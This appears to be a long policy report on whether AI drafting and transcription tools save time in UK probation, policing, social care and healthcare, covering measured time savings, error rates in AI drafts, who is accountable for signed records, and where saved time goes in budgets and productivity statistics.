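| Document | Source | Type of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation notes | Ministry of Justice | Assumption | 10 minutes saved per meeting |
| Police reports | *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* | Users' estimates | 42% less time |
| Police reports | Adams and colleagues | Randomised trial, system timestamps | No significant change |
| Witness statements and related records | Walley and Glasspoole-Bird | Force data, no random assignment | 18.5 minutes more per incident |
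| Lesson plans | Roy and colleagues | Randomised trial, weekly planning time | 31% less time |
| Clinical notes | Rotenstein and colleagues, as summarised by Adams | Clinicians who opted in | 13 minutes less per eight scheduled hours |

Part of the pattern comes from the documents themselves. The next table uses invented numbers for a tool that takes two minutes to set up and does not fill in forms. Reading and correcting its draft takes 35 percent as long as typing the same text from scratch.

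| Document | Writing without AI | Form-filling | Total without AI | Total with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short note | 5 min | 2 min | 7 min | 5 min 45 s | 18% |
| Long case note | 20 min | 2 min | 22 min | 11 min | 50% |
| Police report, typed from scratch | 20 min | 35 min | 55 min | 44 min | 20% |
| The same report, from a template or by dictation | 10 min | 35 min | 45 min | 44 min | 2% |

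The tool is equally good in every row. It saves little time on the short note because setting it up takes nearly half as long as writing the note. It saves 11 minutes on both the long case note and the police report, but that is a much smaller share of the time for the police report, which is mostly data entry. An officer who already dictates or uses a template has most of the benefit without AI. A vendor who timed only the writing in the third row would report a saving of 55 percent, while the records system would show 20 percent.

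Probation notes could resemble the second row or the first, depending on the appointment. A routine appointment at which nothing has changed may need only a few lines, and a tool that produces a full structured summary could lengthen the record. A first meeting with someone just released from prison needs far more. A single average for all appointments, such as ten minutes, does little to help decide when an officer should switch the recorder on.

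Gains also depend on the user's skill. The weaker writers in Hertfordshire gained most, as did the participants at the Central Bank of Ireland who scored lowest on the first test. The same tool, used on the same form, could therefore show a considerable benefit in a trial with recruits and none in a trial with experienced officers.

The rest of the pattern comes from how people measured the time. Users have estimated large savings, but the two police evaluations that used operational data found none. Operational data are also imperfect, because logs count interruptions as work and can hide a small saving. In Manchester, however, officers were as likely to be called away with Draft One as without it, so interruptions made that result less precise but didn't favour either group.

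The Ministry of Justice could still learn something similar about probation. For about four months, some officers had Justice Transcribe and most did not, and the case management system presumably recorded when each officer saved a note. Those times would show whether officers with the tool finished their notes sooner after each meeting, and whether fewer of them were still saving notes at eight in the evening, though not how many minutes they spent writing. Officers who had the tool early on may have differed from the rest, so the ministry should also compare each group with its own record before October 2025.

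## What records are for, and the cost of checking AI drafts

Timestamps on officers' saved notes would show how soon they finish, but not whether the notes are useful to the people who later rely on them. A faster draft is a gain only if the record still serves its purpose and finding the draft's mistakes doesn't use up the time saved.

### What a record does

In February 2024 the National Centre for Social Research interviewed 20 public sector workers and held focus groups with 18 more to follow up the ONS time diaries. Participants generally called most of their administrative tasks essential, and in some cases thought it important to do the work themselves. The 38 participants were chosen for variety and cannot represent the whole public sector, and they may have been reluctant to call part of their own job pointless. But they also complained freely about paperwork, so they were not simply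 defending it.

Some of their reasons were about proof. One participant said litigation was "massive" in maternity care and that "if it's not documented, it didn't happen, basically". A hospital that cannot show that a midwife checked a baby's heartbeat may lose a case even if she did. Records also allow handovers, which is why the probation service requires officers to write enough for someone else to take over. In court, a judge deciding whether a child can stay at home may read a social worker's account of a visit made months earlier, when nobody knew which details would matter.

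The person the record describes may want it too. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told a Scottish webinar that adults who had social workers as children come back and ask to see their files (CELCIS transcript, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*). He called the file a record of their life, "not just a social work record".

Writing can also help the writer. One teacher told the ONS researchers that looking at an individual student and then writing the report "informs my teaching as well". If ChatGPT wrote that report from a list of marks, the result might be free of mistakes and just as good for the parents, but the teacher would not have spent ten minutes thinking about the child.

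This does not make every record necessary. When diarists said they had done something non-essential that day, the tasks they most often named included photocopying, data entry, booking appointments, email and meetings. The examples ONS gives include data entry but not case notes, so the argument for dropping requirements is probably stronger for the fields staff fill in alongside a note than for the note itself.

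### Which complaints a drafting tool can address

The interviewees complained about the volume of administration, tasks that were of little value or that someone more junior could do, inefficient systems, and writing up their work at home in the evening. A drafting tool can help with the volume if most of it is prose, and it can also help with the evening write-ups.

Generative AI does much less to reduce duplication. One participant blamed a lot of extra work on "multiple different computer systems that don't interact with each other", and an AI note-taker can add another. In Dumfries and Galloway, staff edit each note in a tool called Magic Notes and then copy it into the council's case management system. If a social worker takes 15 minutes to write up a visit and five minutes to enter it in each of two other systems, a tool that halves the writing time saves seven and a half minutes, while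 connecting the systems saves ten.

A health worker complained of having to print patients' letters and put them in envelopes because there were no secretaries. AI can't fill envelopes, but it can write the letters, which replaces some of what secretaries used to do. Morgan describes his council's tool as "a Dictaphone and a typist". He had first considered hiring more administrative staff, but with no budget for them, he would have had to cut frontline posts.

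The comparison with a typist is fair up to a point, since typists make mistakes too and somebody always had to check their letters. But a typist who cannot make out a word can leave a gap or ask, while a language model may write something plausible instead.

### What goes wrong in AI drafts

The Ada Lovelace Institute studied AI transcription in 17 English and Scottish councils in 2025, mainly by interviewing social workers. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, told the CELCIS webinar about a draft that described symptoms of suicidal ideation nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker noticed the passage and removed it before the record went into the council's system. Other drafts named the wrong people, or focused on pets and the weather when the social worker wanted to record that the parents' arguments distressed a child.

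Tone was also a problem. One social worker called the way the tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation that summarised the study, the drafts were more formal and clinical than current good practice, and less centred on the person. This could matter a great deal to someone reading their own file 20 years later, even if it matters little to a colleague looking for the date of the next visit.

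Bruff says nobody can tell how common such errors are in social care, because councils mostly evaluate how much time the tools save. Medicine has better counts of errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 doctors at a Californian health system who used an AI scribe in the summer of 2024 and assessed 356 of its drafts.

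| Type of error | Share of drafts | An error of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18% | Left out a discussion of home safety and assisted living |
| Invented content | 11.5% | Gave the patient a history of osteoporosis without evidence |
| Wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | Recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's |
| Bias | 1.1% | No example given |

The doctors found no problems in about two thirds of the drafts. In 5.3 percent, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. The doctors had volunteered for the pilot and were assessing drafts about their own patients, so they may have overlooked some errors. But anything missing from a draft that the doctor would have included counted as an omission, and some of these were probably matters of taste.

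Results from Canada look much worse. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the province's purchasing agency gave vendors recordings of two simulated consultations. Of the 20 AI scribes it approved, nine invented content, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about mental health in at least one of the two tests.

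These figures are shares of products, so they do not mean that 60 percent of notes name the wrong drug. They are still alarming for products that passed. Note accuracy counted for 4 percent of a vendor's score and a presence in Ontario for 30 percent, and a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, points out that the findings cover tools in use up to summer 2025 and that the technology is changing quickly. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

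A vendor and a critic could also quote very different error rates for the same tool if one counts sentences and the other counts notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences and found invented content in 1.47 percent of them. If errors fell at random, a note of 20 such sentences would have about a 26 percent chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult conversations, which would lower that figure.

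A reviewer cannot find every error by comparing the draft with what people said. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that AI-generated summaries used words such as "disabled" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women, and more often left out or played down similar needs in women. Each summary might look reasonable by itself, and a social worker checking one note cannot see a pattern that only appears when somebody compares many of them.

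AI scribes can also repeat an interpreter's errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes in simulated consultations. One carried 11 of 20 interpreting errors into the note, and the other carried 12. A clinician who did not speak the patient's language might well have written down the same errors, so this is not clearly a fault of AI. But if the interpreter leaves out a symptom, the clinician cannot recover it from memory or by reading the draft carefully.

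### Who answers for a signed record

In practice, the person who signs the record is responsible for it. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, found that the guidance agrees most clearly that clinicians must verify the output. Australian guidance makes the clinician responsible for a summary's accuracy, and Manitoba's medical regulator requires practitioners to "verify and validate" AI content before it enters a patient's record. Social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study accepted the same duty as part of their professional ethics.

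Social workers who accept this duty interpret it differently. Some told the institute that they spent two minutes reading a draft for glaring errors, then pasted it into the council's system. Others checked line by line and saved no time. Bruff says that none of them reported errors getting into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in the work of colleagues, some of whom were presumably also confident in their checking.

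Ontario's guidelines called for doctors to review their notes, but the software did not make them confirm that they had. The auditors recommended that it should. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that doctors make any final decisions on prescribing (CP24, 2026). That is true, but a doctor who later relies on an incorrect note may repeat its mistake. A compulsory tick box would identify who was responsible for the note, but would not show that they had read it.

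The law is less settled when an error affects a decision. Bruff asks whether a social worker should bear all the responsibility if an invented sentence leads to the wrong decision about someone's care, or whether the companies that built the model should share it. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, argues that frontline staff are taking on risks they may not be able to assess. She wants employers to protect part of the time saved for reviewing drafts, instead of counting all of it as an efficiency gain. If a council raises caseloads by the full amount a tool appears to save, its staff will have no time to check the drafts.

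Skipping the check could reduce public trust as well. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking*, Meers and colleagues gave 1,127 carers in England different descriptions of a social care assessment. Carers rated the process much lower on nearly every measure, including fairness, when the description did not mention a social worker checking the AI's summary. When it did, they rated AI note-taking higher than manual note-taking on some measures, such as transparency, and lower on others, such as privacy.

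### Why careful people miss mistakes

Reviewers can easily spot a garbled sentence, but an invented one may be harder to catch because it can be as well written as the sentences around it. An omission leaves no trace on the page, so the reviewer has to remember what is missing, perhaps after six more appointments. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of healthcare studies, reports that independent evaluations found higher error rates than users perceived.

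People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

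Checking a case note may be easier, because an officer who was at the meeting knows what happened, while a radiologist has to interpret an ambiguous image. The experiment also used unusually many wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

Better models could make each remaining mistake harder to catch. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* argues that progress may reduce obvious errors while leaving more of the subtle kind. Suppose an old tool makes an error in 20 of every 100 notes, and reviewers, who have learned to distrust it, catch 18. A new tool makes an error in only four, but reviewers have relaxed and catch two. Either way, two errors reach the file. The new tool is still an improvement because it saves staff time on corrections, but the records are no more accurate.

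Employers may not be able to identify careless reviewers by counting edits. In the Californian pilot, doctors made no changes to 14.9 percent of the notes that had editing data, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 percent for one doctor to 69.3 percent for another. About two thirds of the assessed drafts had nothing wrong with them, so an unchanged note may not have needed any edits. The doctor who rewrote most of the text may have been fixing its style.

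### When a faster draft stops saving time

The cost of missed errors belongs in the calculation of time saved. In a hypothetical service, a note takes 20 minutes to write by hand. With AI, the officer spends 8 minutes checking and correcting a draft, which saves 12 minutes. But one draft in ten still contains an error that the officer misses, and each of these costs somebody 90 minutes later, perhaps in phone calls, a corrected report and an apology. Spread over all ten notes, that is 9 minutes each, so the expected saving falls to 3 minutes:

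**expected saving = time to write by hand − time to check the draft − (chance of a missed error × time it costs later)**

The tool saves the service no time overall if missed errors take up an average of 12 minutes per note, which happens when about 13 percent of notes contain one. Above that rate, the service would lose time even though every officer finished sooner.

Checking a draft for longer reduces the time saved at the desk but should also mean fewer missed errors. The next table varies both, again with invented numbers.

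| Time spent checking | Notes with a missed error | Saving at the desk | Later cost per note | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 in 5 | 18 min | 18 min | None |
| 8 minutes | 1 in 10 | 12 min | 9 min | 3 min |
| 14 minutes | 1 in 50 | 6 min | 1.8 min | 4.2 min |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 | None | 0.9 min | 0.9 min lost |

A trial that timed only the officers would rank the two-minute check first, although it saves no time overall. The officer who skims a draft saves the 18 minutes, but the extra work falls to whoever has to correct the mistake, often in another team or a later year.

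Assuming one missed error in every ten notes is probably too pessimistic for mistakes that take up this much time. In the Californian pilot, only 5.3 percent of drafts had a serious error before correction. If doctors had missed every one, at 90 minutes each, they would have lost an average of just under 5 minutes per note and still saved about 7. But minutes are a poor measure of the worst errors. A false statement that a parent is suicidal could influence a decision to remove a child, and no amount of time saved on other notes makes up for that.

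Long notes also take time to read. If six people read an AI-drafted record and each spends one minute longer on it than on a handwritten one, they lose six minutes in total, half of what the officer saved drafting it.

### Handwritten notes contain errors too

The calculation so far has assumed that the human-written note is perfect. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against that assumption. For each of 97 recorded medical appointments, an AI scribe and a physician each wrote a note from the recording. Other clinicians then judged the notes without knowing which was which.

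The reviewers found invented content in 31 percent of the AI notes and 20 percent of the physicians' notes. They scored the physicians' notes slightly higher for accuracy and much higher for brevity, but scored the AI notes higher for thoroughness. Overall, they preferred the AI note in 47 percent of comparisons and the physician's in 39 percent.

Some of the researchers worked for Suki, the company that makes the scribe, and only one physician wrote the notes for each specialty. These physicians had not been at the appointments, so they could not see what a doctor in the room would see, but they could replay the recording, which a doctor writing from memory usually cannot. It is hard to say whether ordinary notes would have been better or worse than theirs.

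A smaller evaluation, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 pairs of clinician and AI notes, each pair covering one real appointment at an outpatient clinic. The clinicians' notes averaged 34.6 out of 40 for quality and the AI's 37.06. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. Eighteen pairs are too few to settle the question, though the pattern matches the larger study.

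Human errors change the break-even point. If one handwritten note in 20 also contained a 90-minute mistake, a handwritten note would take 24.5 minutes on average and an AI-assisted note 17, so the expected saving would be 7.5 minutes instead of 3. If both kinds of note had the same number of missed errors, the tool would save the full 12 minutes. It would lose time only if the error rate in AI-assisted notes exceeded the rate in handwritten notes by more than 13 percentage points. In the study by Palm and colleagues, the difference in invented content was 11 points before anyone had corrected the AI drafts.

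Staff may also write notes late, or not at all. There is less evidence on this, but Morgan says staff in his council's pilot felt they were getting on top of their case recording for the first time in a long time, which implies they had been behind. A draft made straight after a visit, even with a mistake or two, could be more useful to a colleague that evening than an accurate note written the following week. Parker, who wants much closer scrutiny of these tools, accepts that AI notes used responsibly may be as good as a stretched social worker's own, or better.

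AI can also catch things people forget. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, the scribe prompted clinicians about assessments they had missed, including risk. It also recorded a patient's mood as "euphoric" when the patient was not. Prompts are a safer use of the technology than drafted text, because a clinician can easily ignore an unnecessary prompt, while an error in the text goes into the record unless somebody removes it.

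Studies of drafts cannot show whether records are better when written with or without AI, because staff check and sign the notes before filing them. A probation or social work service could test this by recording a hundred meetings, with consent, and having staff write half the notes with AI and half without it under their normal workload. Assessors who did not know which notes were written with AI could then compare the signed notes with the recordings and count any notes that were late or missing.

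## What happens to the time that is saved

If an AI note-taker produces accurate drafts and saves a probation officer 50 minutes a week, the officer could spend that time on the people they supervise, take on more cases or paperwork, or work shorter hours, or the employer could reduce its pay bill. The limited evidence available suggests that most saved time goes into other work and that very little has so far reduced pay bills.

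### From 20 minutes a day to a lower pay bill

If 1,000 staff each save 20 minutes a day, they save 333 hours a day in total, which is about what 45 people work in a 7.4-hour day. But each of the 1,000 still has seven hours and four minutes of work to do, so the department can only do without 45 of them if it moves their work to the other 955.

How hard that is depends on how the department organises its staff. In a team of 23 people who all do the same job, the savings add up to one full-time post, so the team could lose one person and share out the work. In a team of eight, they add up to about a third of a post, which is not enough to spare anyone. If the 1,000 staff work in 125 teams of eight, the department therefore cuts no posts. To cut all 45 posts, it would have to merge teams or pool their cases, and a small office may still need someone at the front desk.

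A saving is cashable if it lowers the employer's spending. According to an analysis of the government's Copilot trial published by Verdict, a technology news site, a year's work by 1,130 civil servants is worth around £50 million, or about £44,000 each. The next table uses the £44,000 figure and assumes that the tool costs £300 a year for each of the 1,000 staff.

| What the department does | Posts cut | Change in yearly spending |
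|---|---|---|
| Buys the tool and changes nothing else | 0 | £300,000 more |
| Merges some teams | 20 | about £580,000 less |
| Reorganises completely | 45 | about £1.7 million less |

Staff save the same amount of time in every row. In the first row, none of that time is cashable and the department costs more to run, but this may still be good value if staff use the time well. The National Audit Office made the general point in March 2024, in *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*, that wide-scale benefits would require changes to business processes.

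Cutting posts need not mean redundancies. In the year to March 2025, 9.3 percent of Probation Service staff left, according to the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025). At that rate, an organisation of 1,000 people loses 93 a year and could cut 45 posts by replacing only about half of those who leave. It would still have to reorganise, because departures would not be spread evenly across teams.

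### Budgets that assume the savings

In March 2025 Peter Kyle said the number of civil servants "will go down" as departments adopted AI (Heart, *'Almost certain' civil service staff numbers will be cut*, 2025). Three months later, he said in the UK government press release on the Copilot trial that the time saved would let staff focus on "faster, more personalised support".

The government's spending plans depend partly on the first of these. Cuts to departments' administration budgets are due to save around £2 billion by 2028–29, according to Civil Service World's *Promising to do more with less has obvious attractions*. The Institute for Fiscal Studies calculated that administrative staff numbers would have to fall by 18 percent to achieve this. Civil Service World's *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates* reports that the Institute for Government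 estimated the reduction at between 29,000 and 40,000 jobs.

Even if AI saves as much time as the government estimates, the saving would not cover the 18 percent cut. A saving of 26 minutes is 5.8 percent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If every administrative civil servant saved that much, and departments used all of that time to reduce posts, they would achieve about a third of the cut. AI would have to save each person 81 minutes a day to cover the whole cut. Newer tools may come closer, but departments would still have to reorganise to use the time.

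Cutting a budget in advance lowers spending whether or not AI saves any time. If the productivity gains fail to appear, as Civil Service World points out, the government will have to top up budgets or accept worse services than it planned. A smaller pay bill in 2029 will therefore be poor evidence that AI worked, unless somebody also checks that the remaining staff are doing as much work as before, to the same standard. The Institute for Government's *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* calls on the chancellor to commit to publishing as much detail on savings as the last government did.

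### What staff say happens to their time

In the ten-country survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, around 80 percent of people who used generative AI said it had made them more productive, and 67 percent said it freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work. But 29 percent said it had increased what was expected of them.

The 29 percent depends heavily on one country. More than half of users in South Africa reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20 percent in each of the other three regions. Without the South African respondents, the overall figure would be below 20 percent. Nearly half of users in technology and digital services also reported higher expectations, but about half of the respondents in that profession were South African, so this may largely reflect the South African result.

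More than 70 percent of users in South Africa, where AI use was highest, also said the technology had changed the scope of their daily work, compared with around 40 percent elsewhere. Perhaps managers demand more once they know everyone has the tool, in which case the same could happen in Britain and the EU. But the South African sample also had more supervisors and younger staff, which could account for the difference, and a one-time survey cannot separate these explanations.

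Higher expectations can benefit the public. If a housing officer used to handle 20 applications a week and now handles 22, the officer may feel that the employer has taken the saved time, but two more families get an answer each week. If the manager asks for a weekly progress report instead, no more families get an answer. The survey question does not distinguish between these cases. The 67 percent is just as hard to interpret, because "more creative or enjoyable work" could mean a longer talk with a tenant or an afternoon spent redesigning a leaflet.

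### What Danish pay records show

The evidence from Denmark is better because researchers there can link what workers say about AI to official records of their pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) did this for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly. It estimated the effect of using a chatbot by comparing how pay and hours changed for users and similar non-users after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

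Chatbot users reported saving 2.8 percent of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. But using chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or recorded hours up to June 2024, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 1 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated that only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains reached their pay.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a later version of the study with data up to December 2024, again found no effect on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. It focuses more on how work changed within jobs. Among chatbot users, 85 percent said they had moved saved time to other tasks, about 30 percent spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure.

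The study also provides the most direct evidence on cashable savings. Employment and total wages changed no differently in workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than in those that did not, even when the workplaces encouraging use also bought a company chatbot and trained people to use it. Any money these employers saved through AI was not yet coming from lower spending on staff.

Some of the saved time goes to work that AI creates. Even where employers did not promote chatbots, 12 percent of users had new workloads because of them. About 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks in workplaces that promoted the tools. Checking AI output and dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35 percent of the new AI-related work, and fitting the tools into existing work made up another 26 percent. The work of fitting the tools in may shrink as employers finish setting them up,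 but checking will continue as long as people are responsible for what AI writes.

The 11 occupations include teachers and office clerks, many of whom work for the state. They also include lawyers, accountants, and human resources and IT support staff, whom public bodies employ too. They exclude nurses, social workers, and police and probation officers. The main results combine public and private employers, and private employers were somewhat more likely to encourage chatbot use.

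Pay is a weak test of productivity in public services, because a teacher on a fixed pay scale who plans lessons faster doesn't earn more. Official records of hours probably also miss much unpaid work, so a teacher who stops planning lessons on Sunday evenings may appear to work as long as before. Few users took more leisure, which suggests that such cuts in unpaid work were uncommon, but that finding covers all 11 occupations, and workers in most of them probably take less work home than teachers do. The data also end two years ago, when chatbots could do much less than today's AI agents.

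### Cutting the work instead

Probation in England and Wales has also tried the main alternative to faster paperwork, which is to give staff less to do. In April 2024 the service introduced Reset, under which officers generally stop seeing people during the last third of their time on licence. Some groups are exempt, including anyone assessed as posing a very high risk of serious harm. Reset was meant to offset the extra work created by releasing prisoners early to free up cells.

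Reset freed some time, and the service spent part of it on very high-risk cases. The National Audit Office reports that workloads fell and that contact with these cases rose by around 15 to 20 percent. But probation officers in 10 of the 12 regions still had, on average, more work than their hours allowed. Officers told the auditors that Reset had not reduced their workloads much, because suspended cases still needed some work, such as enforcement.

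The staff shortage explains much of this. When the service reviewed how long its tasks take, it found it needed about 15,700 full-time staff to supervise people properly, not the 10,300 it had planned for. It had 8,300 in April 2024. The true gap may be larger, because the service assumed staff could work faster than they said they did. For example, staff reported that a first risk assessment and sentence plan took 7.2 hours, but the service allowed six.

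An organisation with about half the staff it needs leaves a lot of work undone. In an average month of 2024–25, 46 of the 108 local probation units were not doing all the supervision the rules require. An officer in such a unit who saves an hour can spend it on work they would otherwise have skipped. The people they supervise may benefit, but the officer will feel just as busy, and nobody can cut a post.

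The Ministry of Justice forecasts that its note-taker, Justice Transcribe, will save 450,000 hours a year. That is equivalent to about 280 full-time staff, if each works 37 hours a week for 44 weeks. The Probation Service expects to be short of 3,150 staff in 2026–27, even after recruitment and measures such as Reset, so the time saved would make up for less than a tenth of the shortfall.

New paperwork could easily use up the hours saved. In 2023–24 the service counted around 100 national proposals to change how probation works, and estimated that a practitioner would need a week to read the accompanying guidance. Justice Transcribe is also forecast to save each officer about a week a year. The service acknowledges a culture of responding to risk by adding processes on top of existing ones.

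Redesigning a single process might save more time. The service is replacing most of its risk assessment system and expects assessments to take around 20 percent less time. If that applied to all 7.2 hours of a first assessment and plan, an officer would save about 86 minutes on each one. Justice Transcribe would save that much over nearly nine meetings, at the ministry's assumed ten minutes per meeting. Both the 20 percent and the ten minutes are official expectations, but the comparison is a good reason to look at the longest tasks first.

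Reset is not a good test of abolishing unnecessary records, because it removed the appointments as well as the notes about them. Ending appointments can do harm that dropping an unread form would not, because people who stop seeing a probation officer may lose help or supervision. When the auditors reported in October 2025, the probation service did not yet know how Reset had affected rehabilitation or public safety.

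Shorter hours could also benefit the employer. Probation staff took an average of 13.2 days of sick leave in the year to March 2025, up from 8.9 four years earlier. If finishing notes before going home helped bring sick leave back to the earlier level, the service would gain 4.3 days, or about 32 hours, per person each year. That is nearly as much as the forecast saving from the note-taker. Nobody has shown that AI has this effect, and it can't happen if the employer fills all the saved time with more cases.

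### When the public uses AI too

Public servants also have to deal with what other people write with AI. The clearest evidence comes from teachers. In the Danish survey, 10 percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot at work, and so had saved no time with one, said that AI had given them new work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that a large share of teachers' new tasks involved detecting AI-written homework.

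The National Audit Office warns of surges in online submissions, which could have the same effect on other staff. A planning officer has to read a six-page objection drafted by a chatbot to find out whether any of its points are valid. British public bodies must normally answer a freedom of information request within 20 working days, however little effort it took to write.

Suppose a council receives 200 complaints a week and spends an hour and a half on each, or 300 hours in total. An AI tool then cuts the time per complaint by 20 percent, to 72 minutes, which saves 60 hours a week. If the number of complaints rises by 25 percent, to 250, the total is back to 300 hours. A smaller saving can be cancelled out by a smaller rise, so a tool that saves 5 percent loses its benefit if complaints rise by just over 5 percent. Longer complaints would have the same effect even if their number didn't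 change.

Some of the extra complaints may be well founded. A person who struggles to write formal English might once have given up on challenging a wrong benefit decision, but can now send a clear letter in ten minutes. The clerk has more to do, but the council may correct mistakes it would never have heard about. A council that only counts letters cannot tell these complaints from padded ones. It could also record how many complaints it upholds. If complaints rose and the share upheld stayed the same, that would suggest AI is helping people with real grievances.

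### What productivity statistics can show

Official productivity statistics might show the combined result. The National Audit Office describes productivity as how effectively public bodies turn people, assets and money into outputs and outcomes. Statisticians estimate it by dividing an index of outputs, such as operations or school places, by an index of inputs, and they adjust for quality in some services.

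UK public service productivity grew by only 0.2 percent a year between 1997 and 2019, according to official figures cited by Esnaashari and colleagues, despite two decades of digital programmes. It grew by 1.4 percent in 2023 but was still around 4 percent below its pre-pandemic level. This record is a reason not to assume that new technology raises productivity by itself, although it does not show what would have happened without computers.

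The effect of an office assistant would also be hard to see in the national total. If all 500,000 or so civil servants saved 26 minutes a day and turned every minute into useful output, the gain would equal the work of about 29,000 full-time staff. Roughly 6 million people work in the public sector, so that is about half a percent of its working time. This would be more than two years of growth at the old rate but only about a third of the change in 2023 alone, and a recovery in hospital activity could hide it completely.

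The statistics have traditionally been unable to show changes in productivity in services whose output is hard to count, such as policing and defence, because statisticians have assumed that output grows in line with spending on inputs. A police force that writes reports in half the time and uses the saved hours for patrols would therefore show no gain in measured productivity. If it instead cut posts and did the same work with fewer people, its measured output would fall along with its staff.

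Where the saved time goes also affects how the saving appears. The next table assumes that statisticians measure a service's output directly, by counting the cases it handles.

| Use of the saved time | Spending | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Longer meetings with the same people | Same | Same, unless a quality adjustment detects the benefit |
| More cases | Same | Higher |
| Less unpaid overtime | Same | Same |
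| More or longer documents | Same | Same |
| Fewer posts, same number of cases | Lower | Higher |

Unpaid overtime does not affect measured productivity because the measure counts only what the employer pays for. The statistics can also overstate productivity. If statisticians counted complaints, the council that handles 250 instead of 200 with the same staff would look 25 percent more productive, even if the extra 50 had no substance.

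The most detailed figures also arrive late. The Office for National Statistics published its full estimate for 2023 in 2026. With the same delay, the estimate for 2026, when all probation officers received Justice Transcribe, would appear in 2029. Quarterly estimates come out sooner but are rougher.

Time diaries can show more directly how staff use their hours. The UK Statistics Authority describes the February 2024 survey as an opportunity to develop a consistent measure of how public sector workers spend their time. The survey took place before most of the British trials and well before Justice Transcribe launched nationally, so it provides a baseline. A second round could show whether probation staff now spend less of the day on records management and more time with offenders, although other changes, such as Reset, would have affected both.

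Probation inspections can show whether the extra time did any good, which diaries cannot. In 2024 inspectors judged that staff had assessed the risk of harm adequately in only 28 percent of cases, down from 60 percent in 2018–19, though changes in method make the two years hard to compare exactly. If officers use the saved time to understand the people they supervise, the share of adequate assessments should start to rise, even if the caseload and pay bill stay the same.
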